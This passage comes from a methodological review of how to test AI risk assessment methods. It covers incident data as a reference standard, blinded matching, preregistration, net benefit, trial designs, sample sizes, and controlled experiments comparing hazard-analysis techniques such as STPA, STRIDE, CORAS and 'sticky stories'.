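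The evidence for this is stronger for developers than for researchers, but even for developers it does not measure recall. A developer who lists 24 kinds of bias and one kind of fraud gives fraud only 4% of the list, yet may have named the only fraud risk the model poses. Copying also affects the shares, because 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates and the comparison counted them. The cards describe downloadable models, while the incidents involve AI systems of every kind.

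Rao and colleagues also interpret the gaps differently depending on their direction. They call it a blind spot when experts mention malicious use less often than it appears in the database. They call it forward-looking when researchers mention socioeconomic harm more than four times as often as it appears, because such harms develop slowly and news outlets seldom report them. Both readings are reasonable, but accepting both means the database cannot show that a warning was wrong. Incidents are some use for estimating recall, since they can reveal what assessors missed, but almost no use for estimating precision, because a hazard with no recorded incident may be imaginary, prevented, slow to develop or unreported.

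Mengesha and colleagues explain how the bias in these records arises. Before a harm appears in a public database, it must be detectable, someone must recognise AI as the cause, someone must make a record that survives, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition of an incident. The losses multiply across these six filters. If dramatic failures have a 90% chance of passing each filter and subtle harms have a 50% chance, about 53% of the dramatic failures will enter the database (0.9⁶), but fewer than 2% of the subtle harms will (0.5⁶).

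Incident records are more likely to include a shocking reply from an American chatbot than a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, likewise warns that its sources probably undercount emotional dependency and subtle persuasion, which seldom produce a single reportable event.

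A large database does not solve this problem. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) gives totals of over 1,600 reports for the AI Incident Database and over 17,000 incidents for the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news stories. The OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of an event may appear as a separate event. A single entry can also represent many people. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbot conversations that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

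Bias can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI increases reporting, while individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. Even aviation records have gaps, and *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites a finding that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report.

A stricter test is to check whether the organisation involved in each incident had disclosed that type of risk beforehand. Allmendinger and colleagues did this for 1,901 incidents, using 24 types of risk. Companies had already disclosed the relevant type in 45% of cases. The figure was 62% for system failures but 1% for damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

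A company that discloses many types of risk will match some incidents by luck, so the team shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year and counted the matches again. After shuffling, the match rate was 54% for system failures and 29% for the social harms. The companies did only a little better than chance on failures and far worse than chance on social harms. Companies write these filings for investors, so the result shows a gap in what they disclose, but not necessarily in what their risk assessors know.

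### Matching findings to the reference

Someone has to decide whether "the agent may leak client data" describes the same hazard as "the agent can email files outside the company". The answer depends partly on how broad a match the researchers allow. In half of Allmendinger and colleagues' 1,901 cases, the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk before or after the incident. The share without a match falls to 42% when the researchers use 7 broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% when they count any mention of harm from AI.

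Different matching procedures can also produce different matches at the same level of detail. Hornbaek and Frokjaer (2008), in *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, had 52 novice evaluators match the same set of problems with one of four techniques. The number of unique problems and their groupings differed by technique. Researchers should therefore write down their matching rule before they see the lists, and repeat the analysis with a looser and a stricter rule.

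Matchers should also not know which method produced an item. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of how lawyers measure recall in document searches, compares people who judge items with this knowledge to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic until investigators isolated it from the questioner and the spectators.

Medical trials give some idea of the size of the bias. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined three studies covering 83 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged outcomes. The ratio of the unblinded to the blinded odds ratios was 0.86. If blinded assessors found that a treatment reduced the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, unblinded assessors would typically have reported a reduction of about 31%. Comparisons between different trials are less consistent, and one that adjusted for other differences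 in design found no exaggeration. But hiding the method from matchers takes little effort, so there is not much reason to risk the bias.

Someone who takes no further part in the study rewrites all the items in one format, removes any words that would reveal which method produced them, and mixes the lists. Two people then match the items independently, and a third settles their disagreements. Several items that describe the same hazard count as one match, so splitting a hazard into several items does not increase the count.

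Experts should then judge the unmatched items, still without knowing which method produced them, because some may be real hazards that the reference standard lacks. Suppose they accept 6 of the 18 unmatched items from method A and 1 of the 5 from method B, and all seven are different hazards. The reference standard grows to 27 hazards. Recall becomes 18/27 = 0.67 for A and 11/27 = 0.41 for B, so A's lead in unweighted recall grows from 0.10 to 0.26.

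### Fixing the primary outcome in advance

In the worked example, supporters of method A could report recall, and supporters of method B could report precision or weighted recall. If researchers choose the outcome after seeing the data, they can usually find one that favours the method they prefer. Even if two methods are equally good, a trial that measures five independent outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, has a 23% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁵).

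Researchers therefore name one primary outcome before the trial begins and treat the others as secondary. This is standard practice in medicine, but many researchers have not kept to it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, cites a comparison of 102 trials with their original plans. In 62% of the trials, at least one primary outcome had been changed, added or dropped by the time the results were published. In a second group of 48 trials, 40% had primary outcomes that differed from the plan. None of the 150 reports mentioned a change.

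A trial of a risk assessment method needs an especially detailed plan, because the severity weights, the matching rule and the reference standard can each alter the result. Researchers may change the plan if they report the changes and do not base them on the results for each group. In the guide's example, researchers added hospital admissions for heart problems to a trial's primary outcomes after an analysis that concealed the treatment groups showed fewer deaths than expected.

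### The costs of misses and false alarms

If the outcome is a decision, the researchers must also say how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a company assesses 100 systems, 10 of which are dangerous. With method C, managers hold back 9 of the dangerous systems and 21 harmless ones. With method D, they hold back 6 dangerous systems and 3 harmless ones. Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous system than to delay a harmless one.

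Net benefit, a measure from medical statistics, combines the two kinds of mistake. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives a formula that, for this example, amounts to:

net benefit = (dangerous systems held ÷ all systems) − (harmless systems held ÷ all systems) × t/(1 − t).

Here t is the probability of danger at which a manager would be indifferent between holding a system and releasing it. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, t is 0.1 and t/(1 − t) is 1/9. If they are equally bad, t is 0.5 and t/(1 − t) is 1. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes how doctors usually compare a model with treating everyone and treating no one. The equivalents here are holding every system and releasing every system.

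| Policy | Net benefit if a miss costs 9 times as much | Net benefit if the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Method C | 0.067 | −0.12 |
| Method D | 0.057 | 0.03 |
| Hold every system | 0 | −0.80 |
| Release every system | 0 | 0 |

Method C is slightly better than D when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, but when the two are equally bad, C is worse than releasing every system without an assessment. People at the same company may disagree about how bad each error is, so researchers should calculate net benefit over the whole range that the decision-makers consider reasonable. In this example, C is better than D if a miss is more than 6 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is more than 69 times as bad, the company would do best to hold every system and use neither method.

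## Choosing the comparison and the study design

After choosing an outcome, researchers have to estimate what it would have been without the method. They usually estimate this from a control group, so the result depends on what that group does and how people end up in it.

### What the control group does

Psychotherapy research shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, a meta-analysis, patients in group therapy did 0.89 standard deviations better than people who were on a waiting list or received minimal attention. They did only 0.28 better than patients in usual treatment and 0.12 worse than patients in other active programmes, and neither of these two differences was statistically significant. The comparisons came from different trials, so other differences between the trials may explain part of the gap.

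Freedland, King and colleagues (2019), in *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*, report the advice of an expert panel that the US National Institutes of Health convened. The panel agreed unanimously that researchers should choose the comparison that best serves the main purpose of the trial. A trial of a risk assessment method has at least six options:

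| Comparison condition | Question it answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No method | Is assessing the system better than not assessing it? | Works only for outcomes such as decisions or incidents |
| Usual practice | Would this organisation gain by switching? | Practice varies between organisations |
| Equal time without structure | Does the structure help, or only the time spent thinking? | Few organisations work this way |
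| Placebo checklist | Do these particular items help, or would any list do? | Placebo items may prompt real findings |
| Rival method | Which of two methods is better? | The difference may be small, so the trial must be large |
| Simple statistical rule | Do assessors add anything to the record of past incidents? | The rule cannot anticipate new hazards |

A group with no method lists no hazards, so its recall is zero and any method would beat it. If researchers ask that group to write a list anyway, they are instead testing the condition with equal time but no structure.

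Managers deciding whether to adopt a method would naturally compare it with usual practice, which is hard to describe. *Methodological limitations of psychosocial interventions in patients with an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD)*, a review of 12 studies of heart patients, found that eight used usual care as the comparison. Two of the eight gave no details of it, and usual care differed greatly among the other six. The measured benefit of a new treatment shrinks as the control group receives more care.

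For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of how AI affects human performance. One pointed out that a control group always has some technology. Programmers, for example, had autocomplete before they had AI assistants. Similarly, an engineer with no formal assessment method can ask a chatbot for a list of hazards. Researchers should therefore record what the control group did, including any use of AI.

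A placebo checklist has the same length and layout as the real one but leaves out the items that are supposed to work. Participants in both groups then believe they have a method, which makes their expectations similar. *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions*, a paper on chronic pain, warns that a control condition designed to be credible may contain active ingredients by accident. For example, a seemingly inert item such as "describe the system's users" could remind an assessor that some of them are children.

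Researchers who test a method against a rival also have to guard against their own preference for one of them. Freedland and colleagues warn that investigators who favour one treatment can bias the outcome. One remedy is to let supporters of each method write the training materials for it.

A statistical rule needs no assessors. It might, for instance, list the ten most common kinds of hazard in past incidents with similar products. If trained assessors who spend a day on each system find no more than the rule does, the company could save their time.

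### Equal time and training

Suppose the people using a new method get a half-day course and three hours for the assessment, while the control group gets one hour and no course, and the method group's recall is 0.20 higher. If each extra hour raises recall by 0.05 whatever the method, the two extra hours account for half of the difference. The course may account for some of the rest, because any course on AI hazards could help people notice them.

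*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this problem confounding. If one group receives an AI tool and dedicated training, researchers cannot separate the effects of the two. The guidelines contain 33 recommendations based on practice in medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. They concern trials that give some people access to AI, but most of their advice also applies when the treatment is a checklist. They recommend keeping conditions identical except for the treatment and recording how much effort participants make.

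To test a method's structure, researchers should therefore give both groups the same number of hours and give the control group a course of equal length on AI hazards in general. But equal time can be unfair to a slow but thorough method. If a manager wants to know whether to replace current practice, each group should take the time its method normally requires, and the researchers should report the hours alongside recall.

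### Designs that randomise individuals

In a parallel randomised trial, researchers recruit assessors, record their experience, and randomly assign each one to a method or to the comparison condition. Both groups assess the same systems. Graders then score the lists without knowing who used which method, and the difference between the groups' average scores estimates the effect. Randomisation matters because the people who volunteer to try a new method are often the most skilled or motivated. For trials with fewer than 500 participants, the guidelines suggest sorting people by expertise and experience with AI, then randomising within each category. The main weakness of a parallel trial is that it needs many assessors, because they differ greatly in skill and those differences are hard to separate from the method's effect in a small group.

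A crossover trial avoids most of this noise by comparing each person with themselves. Half of the assessors use the method in the first session and work without it in the second, and the other half do the reverse. Each session needs a different system, because assessors would remember the hazards of the first one. The researchers calculate the difference between each person's results with and without the method, then average the differences across the two orders.

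Alternating the order cancels out the effect of practice. Suppose the method raises recall by 0.10 and practice raises everyone's recall by 0.04 in the second session. People who use the method first do 0.06 better with it, because practice helped them in the session without it. People who use it second do 0.14 better. The average is 0.10, which is the method's actual effect.

Alternating the order of the conditions does not cancel out carry-over, which occurs when the first condition still affects people in the second session. Suppose the checklist's true effect is 0.10 and there is no practice effect, but people who use the checklist first remember enough of it to keep half of its benefit. Their measured difference falls to 0.05, while the other group's remains 0.10. The trial's estimated effect is then 0.075, a quarter too low.

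Drug researchers reduce carry-over with a washout, a pause long enough for the first drug to leave the body. But a pause won't make people unlearn a checklist. In *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) reviewed 67 crossover experiments and found that only three included a washout. The reported lengths ranged from 30 minutes to a day. Only two of the 67 experiments included carry-over in their statistical model, although all 67 came from papers that cited guidelines recommending this.

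Some researchers test for carry-over and, if they find it, use only the data from the first session. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) explains that this procedure biases the estimate. It also cites the view that researchers should use a crossover only when they expect minimal carry-over. A crossover is therefore more suitable for comparing two software tools, which researchers can take away from participants, than for testing a checklist that participants may remember.

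A factorial trial tests two or more things at once. To study a checklist and a training course, for example, researchers randomly assign assessors to four groups: checklist only, course only, both, or neither. They estimate the checklist's effect by comparing the two groups that had it with the two that didn't, and the course's effect the same way. Every assessor therefore contributes to both estimates. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* used a related design, in which three groups in separate rooms applied three techniques to three systems.

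A factorial trial works less well when one treatment changes the effect of the other. If the checklist raises recall by 0.20 among trained people but has no effect among untrained people, the average effect of 0.10 describes neither group. Researchers can test for such an interaction, but according to the guidelines, this requires about four times as many participants as testing a main effect.

### Designs for teams and organisations

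If one engineer in a team has the new checklist, colleagues in the control group may soon use it too, which makes the method look less effective than it is. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole teams. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a study of biological threats that randomised 15 red-team cells to have either a language model and the web or only the web. The main weakness of randomising teams is that members of a team tend to perform alike, so four people from one team provide less information than four who work separately.

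Staggered introduction, also called a stepped-wedge trial, suits an organisation that intends to adopt a method everywhere. Researchers draw lots to decide the order in which departments start. They measure the outcome in every department each month, and compare departments that have started with those still waiting. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that companies often introduce products in phases anyway, so a study need not cost much. If a company chooses the order itself, the comparison is still informative as long as its reasons, such as limited server capacity, have nothing to do with how well the departments perform.

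The main weakness is that the method becomes more common over the same months in which other conditions change. If a safer model arrives halfway through the trial, most assessments with the new method will concern that model. Researchers must therefore compare departments within the same month, rather than early months with late ones. Waiting can also change behaviour. Freedland and colleagues cite analyses of treatments for depression and social anxiety in which people on waiting lists improved less than people assigned to no treatment. A department that expects a new checklist in March may likewise postpone its own review in January.

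Researchers can avoid waiting for new incidents by applying the methods retrospectively. They collect systems that companies released several years ago, some of which later caused harm. They reconstruct what was known on the release date, remove all later information, and randomly assign assessors to methods. They then compare the assessors' warnings with what happened.

The main weakness of this design is hindsight. An assessor who recognises a notorious chatbot will predict its failure whichever method they use, and so will a language model trained on the news coverage. Researchers can change the names, choose less famous cases, and ask assessors afterwards whether they recognised the system. They also need to include systems that caused no recorded harm, because otherwise an assessor could get a perfect score by predicting harm every time.

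### How many assessors a trial needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in recall of 0.10, for example from 0.50 to 0.60, when the standard deviation between assessors is 0.15. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real, and they use a two-sided test at the 5% level. These two choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 from the normal distribution. For a parallel trial:

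assessors per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² ÷ 0.10² = 35.3, or 36 after rounding up.

The trial needs 72 people in all. In a crossover trial, the calculation depends on how closely a person's two scores agree. With a correlation of 0.6:

variance of each person's difference = 2 × 0.15² × (1 − 0.6) = 0.018

assessors in total = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.018 ÷ 0.10² = 14.1, or 15 after rounding up.

These formulas treat the standard deviation as known, but researchers must estimate it from the data, so they should add about two people to the crossover trial and one to each arm of the parallel trial. Even so, the crossover trial needs about a quarter as many people as the parallel trial, which explains why small crossover trials are common. Mills, Chan and colleagues (2009), in *Design, analysis, and presentation of crossover trials*, found a median sample of 15 in 116 medical trials.

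If the researchers randomise teams, they must also allow for similarity within a team. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between teams. With teams of four and an intraclass correlation of 0.3:

multiplier = 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9

assessors per arm = 35.3 × 1.9 = 67.1, or 68 people in 17 teams.

This calculation assumes that each member writes a separate list. If each team submits one joint list, the team is one observation. With the same standard deviation of 0.15 between teams, the trial would need 36 teams per arm, or 288 people in all. The study of 15 red-team cells found no significant difference (p = 0.64), but even with an equal split between arms, so few teams would give 80% power only to detect differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more.

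The required sample grows quickly as the expected effect shrinks. If a rival method is already good and the new one adds only 0.05 to recall, a parallel trial needs 142 people per arm. The original example's rise of 0.10 is also optimistic, because it equals two-thirds of a standard deviation, and the guidelines advise researchers without earlier data to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4. They also recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims, because false positives in a young field can set bad precedents. At that threshold, with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, the parallel trial would need 167 people per arm.

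Few groups that study AI risk assessment could recruit so many specialists. A smaller trial can still be worthwhile if the researchers report the range of effects consistent with the results and share their data so that others can combine it with their own. But finding no significant difference in a trial with 15 people per arm would not show that the method doesn't work.

### Blinding, preregistration and attrition

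Assessors will know whether they are using a checklist, but researchers can avoid revealing which group they expect to do better, as they did in the experiment with three safety techniques. Expectations can distort the result in either direction. According to the guidelines, people who know they are in the control group may become discouraged and make less effort, or may work harder to prove that they don't need the tool. The guidelines recommend reporting separately whether participants, administrators, graders and analysts knew the assignments. Researchers can keep analysts from knowing by labelling the groups X and Y until the main calculation is complete.

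Researchers should preregister the trial by publishing a dated plan before they collect data. Besides the primary outcome, the plan should state the sample size, the statistical analysis and the grounds for excluding participants. Otherwise they could decide that a participant with an inconvenient score had misunderstood the task, and exclude that participant. Preregistration has not been routine in AI evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, noted that the field had no design or reporting standards for trials of how AI affects human performance. It referred researchers to medical guidelines and public trial registries.

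The 2026 guidelines are meant to fill this gap, although nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow them are better. They also contain at least one error, in an example about attrition (the loss of participants during a trial). In the example, the control participants who struggle most drop out, and the guidelines say that this exaggerates the benefit of AI. It would actually make the benefit look smaller, because the remaining control participants would be more skilled. The benefit would look larger if the weakest members of the AI group dropped out.

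Attrition is a particular problem in a crossover trial, because a person who misses one session provides no comparison. In *Artificial intelligence to improve clinical coding practice in Scandinavia* (2024), a crossover trial of an AI tool, 17 people enrolled and 15 had valid data for both sessions. If researchers expect to lose 15% of participants, a parallel trial that needs 36 people per arm should start with 43. But recruiting extra people doesn't remove the bias that occurs when people leave the two groups for different reasons.

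Some participants stay in the study but ignore the method. The guidelines recommend an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. Suppose 24 of 36 people use the checklist and gain 0.15 in recall, while the other 12 don't use it and gain nothing. The intention-to-treat effect is 0.10, which is what a company could expect from handing out the checklist to similar staff. The effect among those who used it is 0.10 ÷ (24/36) = 0.15. Researchers should report both, but they shouldn't estimate the second by comparing users with the control group, because people who complete a tedious checklist may be more careful anyway.

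Members of the control group may also obtain the method, or something like it, on their own. Paskov and colleagues describe several precautions, including restricted laptops, separate schedules for the two groups, and an "amnesty" after the trial in which participants can admit without penalty to breaking the rules.

### Why one test system is not enough

A checklist with five questions about data leaks will do well on a system whose main hazard is leaking data. If researchers test it on that system alone, they learn little about how it would work on others. The guidelines list a similar error, measuring programming ability with a single coding task, among their threats to validity.

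Recruiting more assessors does not solve this problem. Suppose the method's true effect has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.08 across systems. A trial with one system and a thousand assessors would measure the effect on that system precisely, but the result could easily differ from the mean by 0.08. With eight systems chosen at random, the typical error from this source falls to 0.08 ÷ √8, or about 0.03.

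Researchers should assess each system equally often with each method, so that neither method gets the easier systems. They should also choose the systems before seeing how the method performs on them, and include several types, such as a chatbot, a hiring tool and an agent that can send emails. The developers of a method should not choose alone, because they are likely to think first of systems that suit it.

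### What trials can show about rare catastrophes

Catastrophes are too rare for a trial to compare two methods by counting them, so some critics might conclude that controlled trials are useless for the risks that matter most. But the claim that a method prevents catastrophes depends on a chain of smaller claims, and researchers can test many of them by randomisation:

| Claim | What researchers can randomise |
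|---|---|
| The method helps people find dangerous faults | Which method assessors use on systems with planted faults |
| Managers act on the findings | Which version of a report managers receive |
| The resulting safeguard works | Whether red teams attack a system with or without it |
| The AI system would help someone cause harm | Whether participants have access to it |
| Someone will attempt the harm and succeed | Nothing, for practical and ethical reasons |

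Researchers can then combine the results. Suppose a new method raises the share of dangerous faults that assessors find from 40% to 60%. Managers act on 70% of the findings, and their fixes work 80% of the time. With the old method, the company removes 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 22.4% of the dangerous faults. With the new one, it removes 33.6%. The share that remains falls from 77.6% to 66.4%, a reduction of about 14%. If every fault is equally likely to cause a catastrophe, the risk from these faults also falls by about 14%, whatever its original level.

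This estimate is much better than a survey of users, but it depends on assumptions that the trials may not test. Managers may be less willing to act on the additional faults if those are harder to explain, and the faults most likely to cause a catastrophe may be the ones that every method misses. The company also needs an estimate of the original risk to decide whether a 14% reduction is worth the cost.

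Trials that measure how much an AI system would help an attacker have further limits. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and constraints are different. They must also restrict participants to a few ways of causing harm. A practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that if AI gives people no advantage in one way of causing harm, researchers still can't rule out an advantage in the ways they did not study.

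## Comparing methods for finding hazards

Most controlled experiments on hazard-finding methods come from safety engineering and computer security, and most of the analysts were students. Only a few of the experiments concern tools made for AI. Several recorded both how well people performed with a method and how highly they rated it, so it is possible to check whether ratings predict performance.

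### Fault trees, FMEA and STPA

In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared three techniques on three systems, including the software that controls a train's doors.

Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works backwards to its causes. Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. If the accident is a passenger falling from a moving train, an engineer might begin by writing down that a door must be open while the train is moving. The engineer then lists the possible causes of the open door, such as a wrong command or a broken actuator, and continues until the causes need no further explanation. The finished tree shows the smallest combinations of events that would produce the accident.

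Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from the ways each part can fail. For example, a sensor could report that an open door is closed, and the train would then depart with the door open.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson has developed since 2004, treats a system as a set of control loops. The engineer lists the commands a controller can give and asks when giving or not giving each one would be dangerous. For example, a train's controller creates a danger if it gives the command to open the doors while the train is moving, or fails to give it during a fire. This analysis can reveal accidents in which every component works as designed. The software might open the doors in any emergency because nobody specified that the train must stop first.

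Abdulkhaleq and Wagner recruited 21 students at the University of Stuttgart in 2014 and randomly divided them into three groups of seven. Each group analysed the train doors, then an anti-lock braking system, then an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The researchers rotated the techniques so that each group used each one once. Before each analysis, the students had two hours of training. Each group then had two hours to analyse the system and agree on a list of software safety requirements, such as a rule that the doors must stay shut while the train is moving.

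| Average per analysis | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The share of requirements reported differed statistically significantly between every pair of techniques. STPA also took significantly longer than the other two. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured efficiency by time alone, which puts STPA last, but STPA users still reported the most per hour, at 23% of the requirements, compared with 21% for FMEA and 16% for fault trees. They may have run out of time, since their average was only four minutes below the limit.

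The students' ratings barely reflected these differences. After each analysis they answered 12 questions about how applicable, understandable and easy to use the technique was. The paper's abstract reports no significant differences, but in its detailed results the students rated STPA significantly more applicable than FMEA (p = 0.003). The other eight comparisons were not significant. The students rated fault trees about as highly as STPA, although they reported nearly twice as many requirements with STPA.

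The shares are a weaker measure of thoroughness than they appear. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner don't report the number of requirements on each list, and they calculated the shares against the groups' own pooled, unchecked findings. The three average shares also add up to exactly 100%. If two groups had reported the same requirement and the total had included it only once, the sum would have been higher. Either the groups never overlapped, which is unlikely because they studied the same train door, or the total included duplicates. If it included duplicates, the shares show only the relative lengths of the lists. For example, three groups that all found the same ten requirements would each have scored 33%, even though each had found every requirement in the pool.

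The classification of requirement types may also have favoured STPA, because part of it came from Leveson's own book. Each group submitted a joint list, so the comparison depends on nine lists, three for each technique. The experiment is reasonable evidence that novices write down more with STPA, but it does not show that what they write is correct or complete.

### Two variants of STRIDE

Two experiments on computer security, both on STRIDE, did check whether the findings were correct. STRIDE is Microsoft's method for finding threats in the design of a system before anyone builds it. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts draw a diagram of how data moves through the system and search it for these threats. They examine one component at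 a time in the per-element variant, and pairs of components that exchange data in the per-interaction variant. According to STRIDE's documentation, both variants lead to the same number of threats.

In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) compared two STRIDE variants using 110 master's students, randomly grouped into 27 teams. Each team used one variant to analyse a home monitoring system in a four-hour session. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma later repeated the comparison with 45 students in 22 teams, nearly all of them pairs.

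| Average per team | Original: per element | Original: per interaction | Replication: per element | Replication: per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| False threats | 14.2 | 15.0 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Recall | 0.62 | 0.49 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.50 | 3.57 |

In the original experiment, only the difference in recall was significant (p = 0.028). This is modest evidence, because recall was one of three main outcomes and Tuma and Scandariato did not adjust for multiple tests. Unequal task sizes are unlikely to explain the difference. Each team drew its own diagram, and Tuma marked each team against a list of threats made for its diagram. The per-element teams drew slightly smaller diagrams, which could have left them fewer threats to miss, but the correct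 and missed threats add up to about 23 per team in both groups.

The students in both groups found their variant easy to learn but tedious, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much they liked it. They were fairly good at judging their own accuracy. Most believed that 50–75% of the threats they had listed were correct, and average precision was 60%. However, no student used both variants, so they had no basis for judging which one found more threats.

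In the replication, the per-interaction teams did slightly better, but the difference was again not significant. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent, meaning that any difference was smaller than 0.5 correct threats per hour or 5 percentage points of precision, but the data could not establish this. They conclude that the variants are not equivalent, but failing to show equivalence does not prove a difference. With so few teams, a single one could noticeably change the average. One per-interaction pair found 10.8 correct threats per hour, while also listing 30 false ones. Without that pair, the group's average falls from 3.57 to 2.77, close to the per-element average.

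Because Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall, the original experiment's only significant result remains untested. In their study, most per-element teams said they did not like their variant, while the per-interaction teams said they quite liked theirs. Mbaka and Tuma suggest that this explains why the per-interaction teams were slightly more productive, but people may also like a method more when their work is going well.

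Neither experiment shows whether teams found the threats that mattered most. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared STRIDE with an extended version, eSTRIDE, in which analysts first identify the system's valuable assets and then follow whole scenarios through the diagram. Teams found the same number of threats in a given time with both methods, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones. The participants were professionals, which makes the study more realistic than the student experiments, but there were only 15 of them, at two automotive organisations. Each organisation had one team per method, so a single talented team could account for much of the result.

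### Actual and perceived efficacy in security

Another series of security experiments measured both what people achieved with a method ("actual efficacy") and what they thought of it ("perceived efficacy"). In *An Experimental Comparison of Two Risk-Based Security Methods* (Labunets, Paci and colleagues, 2013), 28 master's students used CORAS, a visual method in which analysts draw diagrams of threats and their consequences, and SREP, a textual method. The students identified threats more effectively with CORAS and security requirements slightly more effectively with SREP. They rated CORAS higher overall and were more willing to use it again.

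The ratings therefore matched performance on threats but not on requirements. The advantage on threats was also hard to reproduce. According to Mbaka and Tuma's review of earlier work, a replication with students found the two methods statistically equivalent in the quality of the threats and security controls people identified.

*An experiment on comparing textual vs. visual industrial methods* (Labunets, Paci and Massacci, 2014) then compared CORAS, a visual method, with SecRAM, a textual method that the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL uses. Twenty-nine master's students applied both to an electricity network. The researchers counted the specific threats and security controls that the students identified, and gave them a questionnaire based on the Technology Acceptance Model, which covers how useful and easy to use people find a technology. The two methods did not differ in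 what the students found with them, but the students preferred CORAS.

An organisation that chose between these two methods based on a survey of their users would have picked CORAS and expected better results from it. CORAS might still have been a sensible choice, since staff are more likely to keep using a method they like, but the students' results gave no reason to expect that it would help staff find more threats or better controls.

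People do not always prefer diagrams. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, cite a later study by Labunets and colleagues in which tables and diagrams were equivalent in actual and perceived efficacy. The replication paper also describes a comparison of two kinds of fault tree, first with seven doctoral students and then with 11 practitioners. The results were similar in quality, although the participants' opinions of the methods differed in some respects.

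### Stories about AI harms

The best-controlled experiment on an AI hazard-finding tool in this group tested whether vivid stories help developers think of harms. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) had watched data scientists at a technology organisation skip or hurry through its responsible AI forms. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, they describe the system they built, which uses a language model to write "sticky stories", short accounts of surprising and severe harms that a developer's own product could cause. In one story, an algorithm that schedules a company's lift repairs gives low priority to the accessibility lift because only one employee uses it, and the lift eventually breaks down with him inside.

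The researchers recruited practitioners with advertisements about evaluating machine learning in general, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about ethics. Each of the 29 participants analysed their own project using two sections of Microsoft's responsible AI assessment. They completed one section without stories. For the other, the researchers randomly assigned them either two sticky stories or two ordinary stories of about the same length, which a language model had written from a simple instruction. The published averages imply that 16 people saw sticky stories and 13 saw ordinary ones.

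| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the section without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the section with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed with stories | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm | 0.31 | 1.38 |
| New subcategories of harm | 0.54 | 1.88 |

The differences in time and in new categories remained highly significant after the researchers adjusted for experience, prior interest in responsible AI and performance on the section without stories. According to the paper's introduction, people with sticky stories spent ten times longer, but the table shows they spent twice as long as people with ordinary stories.

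Some of the benefit may have come from spending more time on the task. People with sticky stories listed about 8 harms per hour, compared with about 9 for people with ordinary stories. But they found about 5 new categories per hour, compared with 2, so the sticky stories seem to have broadened their thinking as well as prolonged it. A third group that had to spend 17 minutes with ordinary stories would help separate the two effects. The experiment is less informative about whether stories are better than no stories, because everyone did the section without stories first and could have improved with practice.

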